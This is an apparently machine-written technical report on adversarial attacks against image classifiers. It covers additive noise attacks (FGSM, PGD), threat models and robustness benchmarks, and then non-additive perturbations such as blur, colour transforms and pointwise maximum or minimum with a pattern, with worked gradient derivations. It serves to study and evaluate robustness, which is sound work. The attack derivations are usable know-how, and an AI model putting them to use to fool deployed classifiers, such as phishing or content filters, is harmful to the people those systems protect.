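# Non-additive adversarial perturbations of images: maxima and minima, blur and other operations

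## Adversarial examples and the additive noise model

In a non-additive adversarial perturbation, an attacker makes an image classifier err by applying an operation to the image, such as blurring it, shifting its colours or replacing each pixel with the brightest of its neighbours. The attacker computes x' = T(x; θ), where x is the original image, T the operation and θ its settings. Most research on adversarial attacks studies a simpler change, adding a small number to every pixel. The field's vocabulary and its standard attacks and tests developed around this additive case, so this report covers it first.

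### Images, classifiers and gradients

A digital photograph is an array of numbers, with three values per pixel for red, green and blue. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels therefore has 150,528 values. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide these values by 255, so that 0 means no light in that colour and 1 means the most the format can hold.

A classifier is a function that takes the array x and returns a score for each class, such as "dog" or "stop sign". The class with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts the function's weights to make the loss small. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is about one image with true label y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it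 is 0.1.

An attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image, the reverse of what happens in training. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry for each of the image's 150,528 values, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of these entries in a single backward pass through the network.

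### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an image altered by an attacker so that a classifier mislabels it, usually while a person still sees the original content. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues posed the search for one as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, the goal is to find the smallest r such that the classifier assigns l to x + r and every value of x + r stays between 0 and 1. The exact problem is hard, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the label l. Biggio and colleagues independently developed a gradient-based attack in the same year, according to the taxonomy of attacks by the US standards agency NIST (2025).

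Later work mostly writes the same thing as x' = x + δ. Here δ is the additive perturbation, a noise array with one free value for every value in the image. Two measures of its size dominate:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of all δᵢ².

The attacker's budget ε is the maximum allowed value of one of these norms. It determines the reachable set, which contains every image the attacker can produce from an original image x. This set is a box around x under L∞ and a ball under L2, in both cases restricted to pixel values between 0 and 1.

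The L∞ box and the L2 ball allow very different perturbations. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image. A common L∞ budget there is 8/255, about 0.031, and a common L2 budget is 0.5. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 budget. A perturbation that changes only one value can change it by 0.5 within the L2 budget, about sixteen times what the L∞ budget permits.

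### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose an image has three pixels and the loss is linear in their values, with gradient (0.5, −0.3, 0.2). The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1. Raising the first pixel by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the loss. The second gradient entry is negative, so the attacker lowers that pixel by 0.1, which adds 0.03. Raising the third by 0.1 adds 0.02. The loss rises by 0.10 in total, the largest increase possible within the limit, because each pixel contributes as much as it can.

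Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this reasoning into an attack on real networks, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The attacker runs the image through the model, computes the loss for the true label, and backpropagates to the image. The attacker keeps only the signs of the gradient, adding ε to a pixel value where the sign is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative, then clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. If the first pixel in the example had started at 0.95, it could rise by only 0.05, and the total gain would fall to 0.075.

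Such small changes matter because their effects add up across the image. In a linear model, the gain in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, or ε × m × n for n values with an average magnitude of m. The gain therefore grows with n even though the budget per pixel stays the same. With an average magnitude of 0.001 and a budget of 4/255, the gain is about 0.00005 for three values and about 2.4 for 150,528 values, which is enough to turn a confident right answer into a wrong one. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same calculation to apply to them.

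Random noise of the same size is far less effective. In the three-pixel case, the eight possible choices of signs change the loss by zero on average, and only one raises it by the full 0.10. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that training on random noise gave little protection. A network trained with random changes of ±ε still misclassified 86.2% of their adversarial examples on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A simple classifier on the same data had an error rate of 99.9% under the attack. These results are for small networks from 2014 and a large budget of 0.25, which people can tolerate on MNIST because its images are almost purely black and white.

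Under an L2 limit, the best perturbation is the gradient scaled to the allowed length. The sign perturbation above has length 0.173. A perturbation of the same length along the gradient changes the three pixels by about 0.14, −0.08 and 0.06, for a gain of 0.107. This exceeds the sign perturbation's gain of 0.10, but the change to the first pixel breaks the L∞ limit.

### Projected gradient descent

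A real network's loss is a nonlinear function of the image, so one large step can overshoot. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, took many small steps instead, changing each pixel value by 1 on the 0–255 scale and clipping the result after each step to keep the total change within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the same procedure from random points and studied it under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. It is called "descent" because the attack maximizes the loss by minimizing its negative.

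1. Start at a random image inside the reachable set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project, that is, replace the result with the nearest image in the reachable set.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, and perhaps begin again from another random start.

For L∞, the projection clips each pixel value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. For L2, the attacker scales δ down to length ε if it is longer than that.

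In the three-pixel example, let the random start be δ = (0.03, −0.07, 0.02) and the step 0.04. The first step gives (0.07, −0.11, 0.06), and projection pulls the middle value back to −0.10. The second gives (0.11, −0.14, 0.10), which projects to (0.10, −0.10, 0.10). This matches the answer the fast method found in one step, as it must when the loss is linear. On a network, the gradient changes from round to round, so repeating the step helps. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, uses typical settings, with a budget of 8/255, steps of 2/255 and 100 rounds.

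PGD can stop at a local peak of the loss and miss a higher one. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they said that isolated higher peaks could exist. Adversarial training uses the same search and trains a model on the perturbed images it finds.

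### Threat models

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one, a claim that the defence works is often either unfalsifiable or trivially false.

The first part is the goal, which is any wrong answer in an untargeted attack and one particular wrong answer in a targeted attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen class instead of raising the loss for the true one. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability, because untargeted attacks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, tend to produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another.

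Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's internals and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only outputs. NIST places "gray-box" cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but lacks the weights. White-box access is a strong assumption, and researchers make it mainly to test the worst case.

Attackers also differ in the access they have. Some black-box attackers receive the model's confidence scores and can estimate a gradient from many queries, while others receive only the final label. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also avoid queries by computing the perturbation on a substitute model, though it may not transfer to the target. An attacker who can submit a file controls every value in it, but one who can only change the scene in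 front of a camera has less control over the image.

The last part is the budget: a norm and a value of ε, or for non-additive perturbations some other limit.

Attacks also differ in whether the attacker computes a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single array that changes the model's answer on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built one by going through a set of images in turn. Whenever the current array left an image's label unchanged, they computed the smallest additional change that would alter the label, added it to the array, and projected the result back within the size limit. With a limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale, the arrays changed the answers of six ImageNet networks of that period on 78% to 94% of images not used in the computation. An array computed for one of these networks, VGG-19,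 changed more than half of the answers of each of the other five. With a universal perturbation, most of the computation is done before the attack, since the attacker needs no gradient for the new image.

### How researchers test robustness today

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks into two families. Fixed-budget attacks, such as PGD, look for any perturbation within a budget ε that causes an error, while minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest one. The usual score for a model is its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack at a given budget.

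The main reference point in 2026 is RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models scored with a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the benchmark's current standard tool. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts as two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The standard budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2, and on ImageNet they are 4/255 for L∞ and 3.0 for L2.

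Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, criticize this standard for ranking models at a single budget, because one model can lead at 4/255 and trail at 8/255. When they varied ε, all ten of their ImageNet models moved at least two places under L∞, and 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five under L2. A model may also score high only because the attack was weak. Cinà and colleagues compared implementations of one of AutoAttack's components on CIFAR-10, scoring each by how close it came to the best result of any attack they ran. The component scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate that a better attack can lower.

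### Why additive noise, and what it assumes

The additive model is common partly because the first attacks on deep networks added noise. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, trace the large majority of later attacks to those first ones. The other reason is convenience. The derivative of x + δ with respect to δ is 1 for each value, so the gradient for the image is also the gradient for the perturbation. Projection takes a line of code, and researchers can use a single number, ε, to compare attacks and defences across papers.

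One assumption behind this convenience is that the attacker can set every value independently, all 150,528 of them in the photograph above. An attacker who submits a file can do this. Kurakin and colleagues noted that an attacker in front of a camera cannot rely on such fine control, although many of their printed and photographed adversarial images still caused errors.

The additive model also lets the attacker lower pixel values as easily as raise them. Each change can be anywhere from −ε to +ε, and the best attack uses both directions. If the attacker in the three-pixel example could only brighten pixels, the second pixel would contribute nothing and the gain would be 0.07 instead of 0.10.

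The third assumption, that pixel difference is the right quantity to limit, is the most doubtful. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, point out that researchers usually pick the norm by default, and that the relation between pixel norms and human perception is not straightforward. For example, blurring an image by averaging each pixel with its two neighbours changes the values at an edge between black and white by a third of the full range, or 85/255. That is more than ten times the standard L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, yet the picture looks only slightly soft. High robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore no evidence about such an image. Akhtar and colleagues accordingly treat the additive form as a special case of a wider problem, in which the attacker may use any image that people would still accept as the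 original.

Attackers outside the laboratory have little reason to stay within the box either. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, not by optimising noise. The sample is small and comes from one product.

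## Perturbations as operations with parameters

An additive attacker chooses a noise array. In the general case, the attacker chooses the settings θ of some operation T and looks for the settings that make the model most wrong:

maximise L(T(x; θ), y) over all θ in Ω

Here L is the classifier's loss on the altered image, y is the true label, and Ω is the set of settings the attacker may use. *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for cleaning such images before classification, defines Ω as the settings that leave the picture's meaning unchanged. Nobody can compute that directly, so researchers use numerical limits instead, such as a maximum rotation of 30 degrees. With T(x; θ) = x + θ and a limit on the size of θ, the formula becomes the additive attack.

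### Every perturbation has a difference image

"Non-additive" describes how an attacker generates and limits a change to an image, not the resulting image. Any operation that keeps the image's size, such as a blur, a rotation or a colour shift, is equivalent to adding the difference image x' − x, where x is the original and x' is the altered version. An additive attacker with a large enough budget could therefore make exactly the same file.

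The limit matters because the difference image can be very large. The three-pixel averaging blur described earlier reduces a one-pixel white line on a black background from 1 to 1/3, a change of two thirds of the full range. An L∞ budget that permits this blur also lets the attacker turn any photograph into a uniform mid-grey, which changes each value by at most 0.5, so a budget that size is useless for defining "still the same picture". Nan and colleagues point out that defences face the same problem. If a defence treats a non-additive change as additive noise, it may have to allow so much noise that the altered image could have come from originals in several different classes.

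A range of intermediate attacks also connects the two kinds. *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2020) attacks classifiers with colour transformations, which recompute the red, green and blue values of every pixel using one 3×3 matrix and three offsets. It then divides the image into segments by colour and gives each segment its own matrix and offsets. If every pixel is its own segment, the attacker can change each pixel independently, and the colour transformation becomes additive noise.

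### What changes for the attacker

A given noise array changes every image by the same amount, apart from clipping, whereas the effect of an operation such as blur depends on the image. The same blur kernel leaves a photograph of a blank wall unchanged and makes a page of small print unreadable. If an attacker reuses one θ on many images, the difference between the perturbed image and the original therefore varies from image to image.

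Non-additive operations can have far fewer parameters than additive noise. A 15×15 blur kernel has 225 weights, while a noise array for a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. The colour transformation has 12 parameters for the whole image, or 192 if the image is divided into 16 segments. But a flow field has 100,352 parameters for a 224×224 image, because it gives every pixel its own horizontal and vertical displacement.

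Small additive noise is so effective because the attacker can change each pixel according to the sign of its gradient. An operation with few parameters doesn't allow this, so the changes usually have to be larger and more visible. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the adversarial images had an average structural similarity (SSIM, a score that is 1 for identical images) of 0.85 with one colour transformation per image, 0.93 with eight segments and 0.94 with 16. However, a small parameter space is easy to search. Rotations from −30 to 30 degrees in steps of one degree, combined with shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, give 2,989 images, and an attacker without gradients could try them all.

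The reachable set also differs in shape from the additive box, which is symmetric around the original if we ignore the limits on pixel values. A pointwise maximum with a pattern can only brighten pixels, so its reachable set lies on one side of the original. Rotations by different angles trace a curve through the space of images. This set is not convex, because the average of two rotated photographs is a double exposure, which no single rotation produces. The set of blurred versions is convex, because the average of two of them is the original blurred with the average of their kernels. However, it does not include sharpened versions, because sharpening needs negative weights.

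Some operations destroy information. Subtracting a known noise array recovers the original image, except where values were clipped, but knowing the pattern is not enough to undo a maximum. With a pattern value of 0.7, for example, pixels of 0.2 and 0.5 both become 0.7. Averaging pairs of neighbouring pixels also loses information, since it turns one-pixel black and white stripes into plain grey. This loss makes images harder to repair and attacks harder to score, because a wrong answer should not count as the model's error if the operation removed whatever distinguished a 3 from an 8.

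### Computing the gradient for θ

Backpropagation already gives the rate at which the loss changes with each value of the altered image, ∂L/∂x'ᵢ. To get the rate for a parameter θⱼ, the attacker multiplies each of these by the rate at which θⱼ changes that value, and adds up the products:

∂L/∂θⱼ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂x'ᵢ) · (∂x'ᵢ/∂θⱼ)

This is the chain rule. For additive noise, each parameter affects one value at a rate of 1, so the sum reduces to the ordinary image gradient.

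In the earlier three-pixel linear model with gradient (0.5, −0.3, 0.2), suppose the image is (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) and the attacker can change only contrast a and brightness b, so that x'ᵢ = a·xᵢ + b. Brightness changes every pixel at a rate of 1, so the gradient of the loss with respect to b is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4. Contrast changes each pixel at a rate equal to its value, so the gradient with respect to a is 0.5×0.8 − 0.3×0.2 + 0.2×0.4 = 0.42. If a may lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between −0.05 and 0.05, the attacker chooses a = 1.1 and b = 0.05, because both gradients are positive. The pixels become (0.93, 0.27, 0.49) and the loss rises by 0.062. An additive attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.13, the largest change here, could raise the loss by 0.13 by darkening the second pixel and brightening the other two.

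On the image (0.1, 0.9, 0.5), the contrast gradient is 0.05 − 0.27 + 0.10 = −0.12, so the attacker should now lower the contrast, although the model and its gradient are unchanged.

The full attack is PGD with the steps and projections applied to θ instead of to the pixels. It often starts from the θ that leaves the image unchanged. In every round, the attacker applies T to the original image, because blurring an already blurred image, for example, would accumulate blur and take the image outside the allowed set. The attacker then backpropagates the loss through the model and then through T. Step sizes need more care than with noise, since one parameter may be an angle and another a distance in pixels.

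The method needs an operation with usable derivatives. For rotations and other affine transformations (shifts, scaling and shearing), Chen and colleagues used a spatial transformer network, a module that approximates the operation in differentiable form. For an operation without usable derivatives, Nan and colleagues suggest training a separate network to imitate it from examples of original images, parameters and results. Otherwise the attacker can use random or evolutionary search.

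### Projection and the identity parameter

For contrast and brightness, projection onto Ω clips each number to its interval. Projecting a blur kernel takes slightly more work because its weights must be non-negative and sum to one. Suppose a gradient step produces a three-weight kernel (0.5, 0.7, −0.1). Subtracting 0.1 from every weight and setting negative results to zero gives (0.4, 0.6, 0), the nearest valid kernel. Setting the negative weight to zero and dividing by the sum gives about (0.42, 0.58, 0), which is valid but slightly farther away.

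Most operations have an identity parameter θ₀, for which T(x; θ₀) = x. For noise it is the zero array, for blur a kernel with all its weight at the centre, and for a flow field zero displacement everywhere. Nan and colleagues note that an operation can have more than one identity parameter. Taking the maximum of the image and any pattern darker than it leaves the image unchanged, as does applying a patch of size zero, whatever is printed on it. An attack can start from the identity parameter, and its budget can be measured as a distance from that parameter.

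### Three places to set the budget

A parameter budget limits the settings of the operation, for example by ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ ε. Chen and colleagues do this in one version of their attack, keeping every entry of the colour transformation close to the identity. A parameter budget can also limit other properties of the settings. In *The Attack Generator*, Assion, Schlicht and colleagues penalise the total variation of a flow field, which is the sum of squared differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels. This discourages tearing and wobbling, but a shift of the whole picture has zero total variation, however large the shift.

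A pixel budget limits the difference image, ‖T(x; θ) − x‖ ≤ ε, whatever operation produced it. This puts all operations on one scale but nearly forbids some of them. For the white line above, the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 would let the attacker mix in less than 5% of the three-pixel blur.

A perceptual budget limits d(T(x; θ), x), where d is a measure meant to follow human judgement. SSIM is one such measure, and it compares brightness, contrast and structure window by window. In the other version of their attack, Chen and colleagues require SSIM to stay above a threshold. Whenever a step takes it below the threshold, an inner loop adjusts the parameters until it is back above. This multiplies the attack's computation by the average number of iterations in that loop.

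### How researchers classify perturbations

*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) uses "non-additive adversarial perturbations" as a heading for geometric transformations, colour transformations, occlusions and deformations. Its list groups attacks by how they change the image, and omits blur and the pointwise maximum and minimum.

Assion and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker instead. They separate the threat model from the strategy and treat an attack as a set of replaceable parts: a measure of success, a measure of visibility, a range of images on which the perturbation should work, and a search method. To demonstrate this, they modified an existing additive attack on segmentation, which labels every pixel of a scene. They replaced the noise array with a flow field and the L∞ limit with total variation. The new attack removed the pedestrians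 from the model's labelling of a street scene. This single example, computed for one image, shows that parts can be exchanged but gives little evidence of how often the exchange succeeds.

Other attacks do not fit the norm-bounded formula. Akhtar and colleagues mention visible patches, as well as unrestricted attacks that replace the original image with a newly generated one.

The taxonomy with the most bearing on budgets comes from Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They ask what the attacker has to preserve, and distinguish five cases:

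- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways nobody can detect.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker receives an image and may change it visibly, if it still shows the same thing.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that looks like a genuine input.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries some payload, such as an advertisement in a spam image.
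- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

Most attacks with blur, colour or displacement belong under content preservation, since they start from a given picture and change it visibly.

### The argument over Lp norms

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences gave the attacker a random image and allowed changes within an Lp budget. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need the changed image to be indistinguishable from the original, and in 2018 they could not find a convincing one. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get past a copyright detector, but the viewers will put up with cropping or a recording of a television screen. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The attackers behind the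 phishing pages that NIST describes don't need indistinguishable changes either.

Even if attackers needed to be subtle, Lp norms would be a poor measure of subtlety, and not only for blur. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is hard to notice, yet for most images it is a large change in any Lp norm. Chen and colleagues' attack, which combines colour and affine transformations, produced CIFAR-10 images at an average L2 distance of 3.73 from the originals, against 0.86 for a strong additive attack. The SSIM scores were nearly equal, at 0.965 and 0.971. On house-number digits the scores were further apart, at 0.86 and 0.96, so the transformations did not always preserve quality. The comparison also relied on SSIM, which is a formula, rather than on human judges.

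Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best MNIST defence of the time, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, under the content-preserving rule. The attacker could freely change any pixel at a distance of more than two from a bright stroke, but no others. The digits stayed legible, and the network's accuracy was 0%. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six queries and with no other access to the model. Mądry and colleagues had claimed robustness only to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, so the test does not refute their claim, but it does show that such robustness is of little use to the operator of a content filter.

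The argument for Lp norms is that they are precise and comparable. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, who helped start the Lp literature, make much of this argument themselves. Images within a small norm ball can be labelled without a person checking them, because if an image shows a cat, so does every image very close to it. The rules are also simple enough for one group to test another's defence. Lp perturbations were originally meant as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, in the hope that its solution would carry over to harder problems. In a separate note, Goodfellow adds that small-norm research can be useful basic research even without a security application.

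Gilmer and colleagues answer that the hope had not come true, because the best defences optimised the Lp score directly and failed under other rules. Measuring Lp robustness had also proved difficult, despite its simple definition, because finding the worst perturbation in a norm ball is NP-hard in general. Researchers therefore rely on imperfect attacks, and three re-evaluations had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than reported.

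A perturbation defined as an operation with parameters can be as exact as an Lp ball. For example, another group can test against "any 15×15 kernel with non-negative weights that sum to one". But the original label can't be assumed to still apply, so someone has to check that the strongest allowed blur leaves a recognisable picture. Operations also lack a common scale, since no rule equates ten degrees of rotation with a certain kernel width. And an attacker who can blur an image can usually crop it too, so robustness to one operation covers only part of a realistic threat. These are good reasons to report results for operations alongside Lp results rather than instead of them.

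### Learning the allowed set from examples

Some changes have no convenient formula. Sunlight moving across a room changes shadows, reflections and colours together. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn such a set from pairs of images, an original x and a changed version x̃. A neural network g, the generator, takes the original and a short list of numbers z, the code, and outputs a changed image. The allowed set is then

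S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

This has the general form used above, with g as the operation and z as its parameters. PGD works on z without modification.

The generator is trained as the decoder of a conditional variational autoencoder. An encoder network takes an original image and its changed version, and compresses the change into a code. The generator then reconstructs the changed image from the original and the code. Training penalises bad reconstructions, as well as codes that stray from the range that a third network predicts from the original alone. The second penalty keeps the codes of real changes inside a ball of moderate size.

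A learned set could easily be wrong, so Wong and Kolter define two tests. The first requires S(x) to contain an image close to the real changed one. A set of every possible image would pass this test, so a second is needed. It requires codes drawn at random to give the real change a high likelihood. They prove that sufficiently good training implies both properties, though they concede that real networks may not reach the theoretical limit.

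For CIFAR-10, they learned a perturbation set from 12 kinds of blur, weather effects and digital corruption, then let an attacker search the codes for the worst case. At a radius of 3.9, the median size of the codes for real corruptions, an ordinary model classified 17.8% of the images correctly. Training on the corrupted images raised this to 37.2%. Adversarial training on the codes raised it to 66.1%, though that model had an advantage because the test used the same generator as its training. A model trained only against L∞ noise reached 50.7%, more than the model trained on corrupted images, which counts against the claim that Lp defences never carry over to other perturbations, at least for this set.

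In a second experiment, the pairs came from 1,000 real scenes, each photographed under 25 lightings, and the task was to label the material at each pixel. Against the strongest lighting attack, adversarial training on the codes gave 35.4% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for training on the photographs. On unattacked photographs under varied lighting, training on the codes did worse, with 41.7% accuracy compared with 45.2%. A learned set may also lack changes that are missing from its examples. If no pair shows headlights at night, the generator may not be able to produce them.

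### The operations compared

The operations below have explicit formulas. The parameter counts are for a 224×224 colour image, and the last two columns ignore clipping.

| Operation | Parameters | Can change | Cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | 150,528 values | Any value, up or down | Any value by more than the L∞ budget, where one applies |
| Maximum with a pattern | Up to 150,528 pattern values | Values below the pattern, upwards | Values already above the pattern |
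| Minimum with a pattern | Up to 150,528 pattern values | Values above the pattern, downwards | Values already below the pattern |
| Dilation or erosion | Size and shape of the window | The extent of bright or dark areas | The inside of a uniform area |
| Blur | 225 weights for a 15×15 kernel | Edges and fine detail | The inside of a uniform area |
| Contrast and brightness | 2 | All values together | The order of pixels from dark to bright, if contrast stays positive |
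| Colour matrix with offsets | 12 | All colours together | Two pixels of the same colour in different ways |
| Affine transformation | 6 | Position, angle, size and slant | The straightness of lines |
| Flow field | 100,352 displacements | The position of each pixel separately | The overall range of values, which it cannot widen |
| Patch | Pattern, position and size | Everything inside a square | Anything outside the square |

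## Taking the maximum or minimum with a pattern

A pointwise maximum compares an image x with a pattern m, a second array of the same size, and keeps the larger value at every position. A pointwise minimum keeps the smaller value:

x'ᵢ = max(xᵢ, mᵢ) or x'ᵢ = min(xᵢ, mᵢ)

Photo editors offer the maximum and minimum as blend modes, usually called "lighten" and "darken". Taking the maximum with a pattern of 0.4 everywhere turns the three-pixel image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) into (0.4, 0.5, 0.9), a change of (0.2, 0, 0). The same pattern turns the image (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) into (0.7, 0.4, 0.4), a change of (0, 0.3, 0.1).

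No published attack on image classifiers seems to explicitly define its perturbation as a maximum or minimum with an optimised pattern, so the derivations below start from the definition and have no experiments of their own. Most of the evidence comes from published attacks on text, black-and-white images and malware detectors whose formulas are equivalent to a maximum or minimum.

### What the pattern changes

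Subtracting the original image from the maximum gives the difference image:

max(x, m) − x = max(m − x, 0)

Taking the maximum of an image x and a pattern m never darkens a pixel, and brightens it only where the pattern is brighter than the image. The result lies between 0 and 1 if x and m do, so it needs no clipping. Applying the same pattern again has no further effect, whereas adding the same noise again doubles the change.

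The minimum min(x, m) can be computed by inverting the image x and the pattern m, taking their maximum, and inverting the result. The discussion of brightening below therefore also applies to darkening, with the signs reversed.

In a colour image, the maximum or minimum applies separately to the red, green and blue values. A strong red of (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) becomes the paler red (0.9, 0.4, 0.4) under a maximum with 0.4, because only the two weaker colours rise. A minimum with 0.4 gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.1), a dark red.

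A reusable pattern works poorly under a pixel budget. Taking the maximum changes a black pixel by the full pattern value mᵢ, so to stay within an L∞ budget of ε on every image, an attacker must keep the whole pattern at or below ε. With ε = 8/255, the pattern changes only values below 8/255, and a brightly lit photograph may have very few of these. On MNIST, where most pixels are black, a pattern of height 0.3 changes nearly the whole background. The attacker can also cap the change for each image by using min(max(x, m), x + ε). Wherever the pattern is brighter than x + ε, the result is additive noise of +ε.

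### Searching for a pattern

A pattern value affects the altered image only where it is the larger of the two values. The rate at which the loss changes with it is therefore:

∂L/∂mᵢ = ∂L/∂x'ᵢ where mᵢ > xᵢ, and 0 where mᵢ < xᵢ

This is a problem for an attack that starts from the identity parameter. The obvious identity pattern is all black, which is below the image almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move. PGD can also get stuck later, because if a step lowers a pattern value below the image, the gradient there becomes zero and PGD cannot raise the value again, even if brightening that pixel would now help.

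The simplest remedy is to start above the image, for example at x + 0.05. If many images share the pattern, the attacker averages the gradient over all of them, and a position can have a nonzero gradient as long as some images are darker than the pattern there. With the two images above and the linear model used earlier, whose gradient is (0.5, −0.3, 0.2), the flat pattern of 0.4 raises the loss on the first image by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. It lowers the loss on the second by 0.07, because brightening the middle pixel lowers the loss by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, while brightening the third raises it by only 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. At the middle position, only the second image is darker than the pattern, so the gradient there comes from that image alone and is negative. If the attacker lowers the middle value to 0, the pattern still raises the loss on the first image by 0.10 and now raises it on the second by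 0.02.

Another remedy replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation that has a nonzero gradient everywhere:

max(x, m) ≈ log(e^(kx) + e^(km)) / k

*Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses this formula to smooth a maximum over a classifier's probabilities, but it works equally well for pixels. In its example, the smooth maximum of 0.2 and 0.1 is 0.84 for k = 1 and 0.2000005 for k = 100.

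When the pattern value is below the image value, a smaller k passes more gradient to the pattern but approximates the maximum less accurately. With an image value of 0.5 and a pattern value of 0.4, the pattern receives 27% of the image gradient for k = 10, but only about 0.005% for k = 100. However, k = 10 brightens a pixel by 0.069 when the two values are equal, which is more than twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget. An attacker would therefore start with a small k, raise it during the search, and test the final pattern with the true maximum.

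### When a maximum differs from brightening noise

If the attacker can compute a new pattern of any form for each image, taking the maximum has no advantage over adding noise. For any non-negative noise array δ that keeps x + δ within the valid range, the pattern m = x + δ gives max(x, m) = x + δ. Conversely, any pattern m changes the image by max(m − x, 0), which is never negative, so non-negative noise can reproduce every maximum. The two methods therefore reach the same images under any pixel budget, and the attacker may as well run PGD with all negative changes removed.

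The choice of operation matters when the attacker reuses one pattern on several images. Adding a single noise array cannot produce the change (0.2, 0, 0) on the first image above and (0, 0.3, 0.1) on the second. Taking the maximum with a single pattern cannot brighten both images by 0.1 everywhere, because the first would need the pattern (0.3, 0.6, 1.0) and the second (0.8, 0.2, 0.4).

Whether the pattern has a restricted form also matters. A flat pattern has one parameter, which can take 256 values in an ordinary image file, so an attacker could try them all. Other patterns may contain only black and white, follow the outline of a word, or repeat one small tile.

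### The cost of changing pixels in one direction

In the three-pixel model, brightening alone gains 0.07 of the full 0.10, and darkening alone gains the remaining 0.03. In a linear model, the two gains always add up to the full gain if no value reaches 0 or 1, so the better direction achieves at least half of it. For a photograph whose positive and negative gradient entries balance, each direction achieves about half.

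Allowing one-sided changes from 0 to ε is the same as brightening the whole image by ε/2 and then allowing changes of up to ε/2 in either direction. In the example, uniform brightening by 0.05 adds 0.02 to the loss and two-sided noise of 0.05 adds another 0.05, for the same total of 0.07. A network unaffected by uniform changes in brightness would therefore be exactly as robust to one-sided changes of up to 8/255 as to ordinary noise of up to 4/255, apart from clipping.

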